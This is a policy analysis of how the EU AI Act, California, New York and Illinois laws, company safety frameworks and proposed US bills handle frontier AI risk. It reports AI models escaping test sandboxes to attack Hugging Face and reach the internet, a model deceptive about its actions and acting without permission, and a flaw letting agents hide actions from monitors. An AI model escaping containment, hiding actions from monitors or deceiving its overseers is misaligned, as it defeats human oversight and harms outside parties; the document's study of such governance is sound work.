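The hacking incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models at that stage. The Act's text supports their doubt. Article 2 applies the rules to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, concludes that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the Act. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament have said that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

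The Commission disagrees. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Regnier later said, more narrowly, that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

The best textual argument for the Commission is that Article 55 covers risks from "the development" of a model. The word would add little if the article covered nothing before release. The Code also requires assessments during development, and a company that started assessing those risks only on release day would find it hard to satisfy Article 55.

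The answer probably depends on what the company does with the model:

- **It has released the model in the EU.** The duties apply, and they should cover the company's own use of the model too. The Code's model report must describe use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.
- **It is training the model for release.** It will have to show at release that it dealt with the risks from development, so in practice it has to begin earlier. Whether the Commission can intervene before release is disputed.
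- **It never releases the model.** Here the argument for exclusion is strongest. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, says the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

A recital only helps to interpret the law and cannot create a duty that the articles lack. But an internal model that hacks a European company might fall outside the exception in recital 97. The claim that internal models and models in training fall outside the Act is therefore too broad, though it is probably right for a model that stays inside the company and harms nobody outside it. The Commission's view matters because the Commission enforces the Act, but the EU's courts have the final say.

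Even if the duties apply, the Act's remedies are poorly suited to unreleased models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market. The Commission can't recall a model that no customer has. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but that power depends on the same disputed question of scope. A request for mitigation would be more useful than a recall. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problems, but he warns that the provider may simply say it has shut the model down and moved to another.

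Pandit proposes checking whether signatories keep their commitments under the Code, which cover developing and using a model as well as selling it. That would help most where a company has already notified the Commission of the model. If a company never releases its most capable model, the AI Office may receive no report on it. California, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

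## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but no official has to approve the framework first. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect in January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit requirements start a year later. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have set a standard for how good a developer's precautions had to be.

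### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote, reached the governor's desk in 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, as well as expensive modifications of them. The text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI legislation. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to:

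- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut it down completely and promptly;
- adopt a written "safety and security protocol" and make sure that staff implemented it as written.

Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have had to keep records that let outsiders repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model, or used it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

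The bill addressed vague promises in two ways. It required the protocol to state its requirements objectively and specifically enough for an outsider to check easily whether the developer had followed them. A court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would also have considered the protocol's quality, including how it compared with those of developers of similar models. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so neither following a poor protocol nor departing from a good one would have decided the case by itself.

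A senior officer also had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The statement had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm, which is close to the question Leveson thinks safety analysts should start from. The first statement was due within 30 days after release, so the bill did not make release depend on a regulator's acceptance.

California's Attorney General could have sued for damages and for court orders to stop violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

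Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

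The first objection is reasonable, although it could equally support extending the bill to smaller models. The second is weaker because the same general-purpose model can draft emails for one user and explain to another how to grow a pathogen. Its developer can't address the dangerous use by looking only at the harmless one.

Newsom criticised the vetoed bill's 10^26 threshold, but did not specifically criticise its binding protocols or its ban on unreasonable risk. The law he signed a year later kept the threshold but not the ban. The working group he appointed after the veto had put more emphasis on transparency, and industry opposition probably mattered too.

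### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

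According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer has five main duties:

1. **Framework.** It must publish a framework describing how it sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and handles incidents, among other things.
2. **Transparency report.** By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.
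3. **Internal use.** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
4. **Incidents.** It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
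5. **Honesty.** It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties, but the penalty section mentions only large developers. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The internal summaries can cover models that the EU's AI Office may never hear about. But they are confidential, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to act on a worrying summary.

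The incident reporting requirements are narrow. If an agent breaks into another company's systems and nobody is hurt, as seems to have happened at Hugging Face, the developer usually doesn't have to report it. The developer would have to report it if the damage exceeded $1 billion and the incident met the other parts of the definition of catastrophic risk. It would also have to if the model had deceived the developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

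The company does not have to argue in any of the published documents that a model is safe enough. Its framework must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release, but the law does not specify what the company must conclude from the review. A company could disclose a serious remaining risk in its transparency report and still release the model if its framework allowed it.

### How a company's own promises become enforceable

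SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the developer fails to comply with the framework, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, therefore describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding.

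This gives the Attorney General a fairly simple case to prove. The state has to show that the company did something other than what it promised in its framework, but it does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

The difficulty comes with the wording. If the success rate of a company's biological-weapons filter falls from 99% to 90% after release, the legal result depends on what the company wrote and where. (The statements are invented.)

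| Statement | Document | Result when the rate falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| "We will keep the rate above 95%" | Framework | A clear violation |
| "We will maintain effective safeguards" | Framework | Open to argument |
| "The filter blocked 99% of requests in our tests" | Transparency report | No violation if it was true, though repeating it as a current figure could be misleading |

A company that promises safeguards that are 95% effective and achieves 94% can face a penalty, while a competitor that promises only "effective" safeguards and achieves 70% may not. The law thus gives companies' lawyers a reason to replace numerical targets with vague terms. A vague framework is also less useful for corrective action, because engineers can't tell from it when performance has become unacceptable.

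*SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, confirms that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. SB 1047's requirement for objective, checkable wording would have removed much of the advantage of vagueness without needing an official to approve anything.

The company can also change its framework without anybody's agreement, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If it expects the filter to fall below 95%, it can lower the target to 85%, explain why and remain compliant. On a British oil platform, by contrast, a material revision of the safety case has no effect until the regulator accepts it.

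Another limit is that a company may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol on request. SB 53 has no equivalent provision, so the Attorney General would presumably have to obtain the redacted text through an investigation or a lawsuit.

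The maximum penalty under SB 53 is also small for companies of this size. It was $10 million until amendments reduced it to $1 million. One violation would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue at most 0.005% of that revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. However, SB 53 does not define a single violation, so the Attorney General might argue that a long lapse counts as many violations.

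Some pressures discourage companies from making empty promises. The framework must address ten topics, and researchers, journalists and rival companies can read it. A company that weakens its framework must publicly explain the change. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must define measurable risk tiers for the AI Office, and may find it convenient to use the same tiers in California.

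How well these pressures work depends on how much companies care about their reputations, and the record before SB 53 is mixed. The Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not consistently good enough. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

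SB 53 is therefore better at making companies keep existing promises than at getting them to make stronger ones. This is still useful, because before the law a company could advertise a careful testing policy and quietly skip the tests, and outsiders would have struggled to do anything about it.

### New York's RAISE Act after amendment

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure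 from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

The ban does not appear to have survived. The amendment replaces the original article of the law with a new one (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of the text with California's but kept several important provisions. The ban is unlikely to be among them. METR identifies only more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports as New York's main differences from California, and a power to keep dangerous models off the market would be a much bigger difference than either.

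The amendment still mentions "due care", but in its statement of legislative intent, where the legislature observes that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. California's law contains nearly the same sentence. A judge might use such a sentence to interpret the rest of the law, but it does not by itself create a duty that the Attorney General could enforce.

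The RAISE Act's remaining remedies resemble California's. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and METR describes the penalties as similar to SB 53's. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the agreed changes lowered the original penalties and created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

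The new office may be the most important difference. The amended law has a section on rulemaking authority, whereas California's legislators removed the Attorney General's power to change, by regulation, which developers SB 53 covers. If New York's authority extends to the content of frameworks, the department could require measurable commitments without a new statute. However, the final version of the RAISE Act dropped its whistleblower protections, according to CSIS, which could make enforcement harder because an employee is often the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test it had promised.

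Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under the act. If a hospital builds an assistant on a frontier model, the act's duties stay with the model's developer.

### Audits in Illinois

A developer can violate its own framework without anyone outside the company noticing. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside assessments but dropped the idea. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, under which every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028.

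According to METR, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on its findings. The developer has to provide all the materials reasonably necessary, but can insist on security measures such as inspection on its own premises. The auditor's report must:

- state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency reports;
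- explain any material departures and the reasons for them;
- recommend how to correct them;
- assess the developer's internal controls.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version. It must also send the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and both can ask to see the full text.

METR calls this audit procedural because the law does not require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe. Suppose a company's framework restricts access to any model that solves at least 80% of a set of virology problems. Its new model solves 78%, and the company releases it without extra safeguards. The auditor can check that staff ran the test properly, recorded the score correctly and followed the rule. If they did, the company passes, even if a model that solves 60% of the problems would be dangerous.

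The auditor may never ask whether the document is adequate, as was the case with British rail auditors before the Ladbroke Grove crash. In Illinois, the audit's legal scope encourages this. An auditor with expertise in model safety might still comment on a weak threshold, but the law does not require it.

A procedural audit can still find serious problems, such as the company testing an older version of the model or managers approving a release before the test results arrived. Because the audit must include recommendations, it is also the closest thing in these state laws to a corrective action programme. METR does not mention any duty to carry out the recommendations, but a developer that ignored one and then broke its framework in the same way again would find it hard to argue that the second violation was accidental.

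The audit could make the wording of frameworks more specific or more vague. An auditor may press a company to replace "effective safeguards" with something measurable, since otherwise there is little to check. But the company pays for the audit and has to publish the results, which gives it another reason to prefer vague commitments that it can't fail to meet.

METR's account of SB 315 does not mention any protection from liability for a company that passes an audit. In a negligence claim, a clean audit would be evidence that the company followed its own rules, but only weak evidence that the rules were reasonable. An audit that found material departures from those rules would help an injured claimant considerably.

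California legislators have considered giving assessments a more direct legal effect. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI models, and a developer facing a claim for injury or property damage could have used the certificate in its defence. AB 1405, from the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Legislators later amended both bills, so these early versions are not a reliable guide to what an assessor must judge or whether an assessment limits liability.

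A liability defence would give developers a strong reason to seek assessment, and would make the quality of the assessment much more important. If the assessor judged only whether a company had followed its own framework, the company could write an undemanding framework, pass, and then use the result to defend itself against claims by people its model had harmed. The defence is justified only if the assessor judges whether the precautions were adequate.

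### The legal effect of the nearest equivalents

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 uses the term "safety case", and METR and CSIS do not report its use in the New York or Illinois laws. California's legislators had encountered the idea in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53, which quotes the working group's report. That report argued that transparency about safety cases would clarify how developers justify their decisions. As enacted, SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments but not the justification for developers' decisions.

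The nearest equivalents to a safety case are the framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models, and the transparency report, which covers one model. In SB 1047, the nearest equivalent was the protocol.

| | Duty to submit or publish | Acceptance before release | Duty to conform | Corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | No | Yes, to the protocol | A court could have ordered changes |
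| SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes, to the framework | Incident reports, but no express power to order a fix |
| RAISE Act | Yes | Apparently not | Yes, to the framework | Faster incident reports and a state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, including the audit report | No | Yes, to the framework | The auditor recommends corrections |

Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to requiring permission to operate a frontier model. From 2027, a large developer may not operate one there without a current disclosure statement on file, and operating without one can cost it $1,000 a day. But a developer meets this requirement by filing the statement and paying a fee, and METR does not describe any review of whether the model is safe.

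The states require a company to conform to its general policy, but not to its claims about a particular model. This is better than requiring it to conform to a full safety case in one respect, because the company can report a disappointing test result without making every figure in its report binding. But if the filter in the example falls to blocking 90% of dangerous requests, the states have fewer options than the European Commission, which can request better safeguards or restrict the model after the necessary investigation. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company broke its framework. If the framework promised only "effective safeguards", the Attorney General may have to argue about what "effective" means while the filter continues to let through one dangerous request in ten.

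## OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Several executives review the documentation, and any one of them can stop the run. These are some of OpenAI's strictest safety rules, and it adopted them voluntarily. California can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework, but the rules do not appear in the framework OpenAI published in May to meet Californian and European law.

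### The incidents behind the guidelines

In July, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face. Representative Casar wrote to OpenAI that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that it had let the evaluations continue both times.

OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule from this period under which staff should pause an activity if an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

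On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error, reached the internet and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff applied it more than an hour and a half late. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In both incidents the company had a warning well before it acted, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

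### Who can veto a run

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the approval procedure in some detail:

1. Staff prepare a safety case covering how they train the model to behave, isolate it and monitor it.
2. A colleague writes a "dissent report", which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the dissent.
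4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

The dissent report is a sensible response to Leveson's criticism of safety cases, because it makes someone responsible for looking for danger. The vetoes also help, since an optimistic chief scientist cannot overrule a worried head of safety.

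The research executive in charge of a run may also be one of its reviewers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the executives responsible for a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a personal reason to take the case seriously. But they presumably also answer for finishing the run, so this accountability doesn't give them the independence from cost and schedule that US nuclear rules require of quality assurance staff.

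In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would ideally give vetoes to the board and technical staff as well, so that they aren't concentrated at one level of management. An engineer may know about a flaw that nobody has explained to the chief scientist, a communication gap like the one at Davis-Besse. Giving every engineer a veto might make it very hard to train anything. Requiring the executives to answer any engineer's written objection would provide much of the benefit while obstructing training less.

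David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's main policy on severe risks, thinks the industry needs to look beyond specific rules. He blames a culture of rushing from one launch to the next, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. His criticism applies to the vetoes because an executive at a hurried company can have a veto and never use it.

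The guidelines also seem to leave open how low the risk must be. They include some fixed tests: The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block progress. Otherwise the executives have to judge whether the argument persuades them. That may be unavoidable for now, but two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same case.

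### What happens after approval

Two kinds of event can pause a run that the executives have approved. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must immediately activate its plan for pausing all affected runs.

As an invented example, suppose a safety case claims that a model cannot reach the internet because a filter blocks every outside address, and the executives approve the run partly for this reason. A week later, an engineer finds that the filter lets one kind of request through. The company pauses this run and any others that rely on the filter because a claim that supported the approval is false, even if nobody has shown that the model used the gap. The team then repairs the filter, looks for similar gaps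 and corrects the safety case. Because the guidelines apply to continuing a run as well as starting one, the executives presumably have to approve the corrected case before training resumes.

The safety case is therefore both a condition for starting a training run and a basis for corrective action, as in British offshore law, but no regulator accepts OpenAI's safety case or can suspend it.

The automatic pause would have helped on 20 September only if nobody had acknowledged the alert. An engineer can meet the deadline by acknowledging an alert at once, then investigate for two hours while the run continues. The 30-minute rule from August handles this better because the activity has to stop unless staff can rule out a real problem.

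After a serious incident, researchers run experiments to find the cause, for example by removing a suspected factor from training and checking whether the behaviour disappears. They regularly update colleagues, who can apply to see the original records. Once the inquiry ends, the company publishes its conclusions and the changes it has made. It should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

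OpenAI also wants to be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, such as to grade other models or generate their training data. This would let it check whether those models have the same fault.

thezvi objects that a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This seems right. An attempt that fails costs nobody anything, yet it shows the same fault in the model as one that succeeds. If the company investigates only successful escapes, it loses the cheapest opportunities to learn.

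### The restart and the November account

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that they could use to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

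This followed the usual sequence of corrective action, but it is unclear whether the executives had a completed safety case when training restarted. The company had published the guidelines only three days earlier and was still putting them into practice.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

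OpenAI separately decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes proceeded without the user's permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so the bad results led to further work instead of ending the project.

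This decision is some evidence that an internal standard can stop a product without a legal order. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company might withhold a model for that reason and still release a dangerous one that users want.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. It describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by OpenAI's staff, and use by customers. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. This extends the company's checks beyond the September guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so its involvement appears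 optional, and a board committee may oversee them.

Outsiders have also begun to examine the evidence. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments "complementing our safety cases", thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will check four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors may well find errors in a safety case, but under the guidelines only OpenAI's executives hold vetoes.

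### Whether the guidelines have legal force

OpenAI writes that safety documentation "should be required" and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that making these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, and it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. If the company continued a training run that its head of safety had vetoed, it would break its own guidelines, but that alone would probably not be an offence.

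The guidelines could become enforceable through OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published on 28 May 2026 and which serves as its framework under California's SB 53. The guidelines and the framework overlap only partly.

| | Training guidelines | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Reinforcement-learning runs | Released models, and some internal use |
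| Safety case before a run continues | Yes | No |
| Vetoes for individual executives | Yes | No |
| Automatic pause after an unanswered alert | Yes | No |
| Search for the root cause of incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publication of the findings | Yes | No general commitment, but reports to authorities where the law requires them |

The May framework does bar OpenAI from deploying a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The company must also document why it considers the risk acceptable and when that reasoning might no longer hold, which closely matches what the EU requires in its model report.

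The nearest equivalent for training is a sentence under which a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development". California's Attorney General could argue that this implies a ban on continuing to develop a model whose risk is unacceptable. The argument is weak because the framework expressly forbids deploying such a model but does not address training it.

The Attorney General would have a better case if OpenAI failed to correct a problem. The framework commits the company to finding the root cause of safety incidents and working on lasting solutions. If an agent escaped and OpenAI didn't investigate why, the company might well be in breach. OpenAI could reply that the framework covers training only in limited circumstances, since it applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones that might evade oversight. But an agent that escapes its sandbox has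 evaded oversight in the ordinary sense. The duty to correct problems may therefore be partly enforceable, even though the condition for starting a run is not.

OpenAI deliberately separated its legal commitments from its other practices. When it announced the framework, it said that practices going beyond current legal requirements remain in its *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group makes recommendations, management decides and a board committee oversees the process. The document also calls for safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, which OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has reached in cybersecurity.

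A reasonable argument for this separation is that a company can try out an ambitious rule more freely if each lapse does not risk a penalty. But the separation also lets OpenAI largely decide which of its promises the state can enforce.

Other legal routes are less direct. The May framework is a public summary of the one OpenAI prepared for the EU, so the full version that goes to the AI Office could contain training rules that the public cannot see. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that every model passes a safety review and then routinely skipped the reviews, the Attorney General might be able to sue over the statement.

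The board might also intervene. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the board's Safety and Security Committee has, at least in theory, an effective right to halt model releases. That right would come from the company's own governance, so it would not depend on SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

Moving the approval procedure into the legal framework would make it fairly easy to enforce, because a court can establish whether somebody wrote a dissent report or ignored an executive's veto. However, OpenAI could later weaken the procedure by publishing a revised framework. Making every technical claim in the safety case binding would be riskier, since it would discourage candour.

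### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI says its halt put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not tell whether rivals applied comparable standards. In December, its leaders proposed common standards under which a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

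Anthropic's policy has moved away from a fixed condition for continuing development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how companies' earlier policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. At one threshold, Anthropic's previous policy also called for an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels, which is close to a safety case.

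The version that took effect in February 2026 relies on published risk reports and drops the pledge to pause if safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Managers can still decide to stop after an unfavourable risk report, but they are no longer obliged to.

The argument for such a change is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a warning in an AI developer's framework that this "could result in a world that is less safe". This is a real drawback of a unilateral pledge, but a company can invoke it whenever a rival is close, which is when the pressure to take risks is greatest. Anthropic can still choose to wait. It delayed the initial training of new frontier models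 by six weeks and described the decision as independent of any security incident.

Google DeepMind uses safety cases mainly to decide on releases. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a specified level of dangerous capability needs a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release. The company then updates the case as new tests and threats emerge. Like OpenAI, it uses one document to approve a decision and to correct it later. The main difference is timing. A case that the company reviews only at release cannot prevent a model from escaping during training. The 2025 version partly addresses this by extending the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

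## Proposals before the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several plans for regulating frontier AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI had made their own proposals. None had become law. They differ mainly in whether a developer may go ahead unless the government shows that a model is dangerous, or must first show that the model is safe.

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. An outside evaluator finds a way to get usable help with a biological weapon from a model that millions of people use. Nobody else seems to have found it. The company expects to fix the problem within a month and wants to keep the model running until then.

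### Three ways to stop a model

Two House bills date from 23 July. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party for the FRONTIER Act, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

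| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government must show | A "covered incident" has occurred | The model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | An imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured |
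| How the developer can object | It can petition the Secretary within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the petition does not suspend the order | It can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to court | Presumably by opposing the request in court |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very expensive AI systems. Under the bill, a covered incident occurs if a model interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage also counts. Most of these criteria don't require anyone to be hurt, so the Secretary could act fairly early against a model that escapes control. In the biological weapons case,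 the Secretary would probably have to wait until somebody used the weakness.

The incident must also happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so the exception arguably no longer covers an agent that has broken out of one. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a company in that position could argue that the attack was still part of a structured test.

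The Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to respond to a credible risk with graded measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. This resembles the NRC's Action Matrix, which matches the response to the seriousness of the findings. However, the Secretary can order such measures only if there is an incident.

The test for imminent catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is easier to meet than it sounds. The Act defines such a risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in California's SB 53, and the risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the Act requires the risk to exist now, but the deaths can come later. The evaluator's discovery might therefore be enough. The developer would reply that "imminent"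 must mean that a disaster is close, and a court would have to choose between the two readings.

According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary can issue a provisional order for 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer has met them. This makes the order a fairly good tool for corrective action, because the developer knows what it has to fix.

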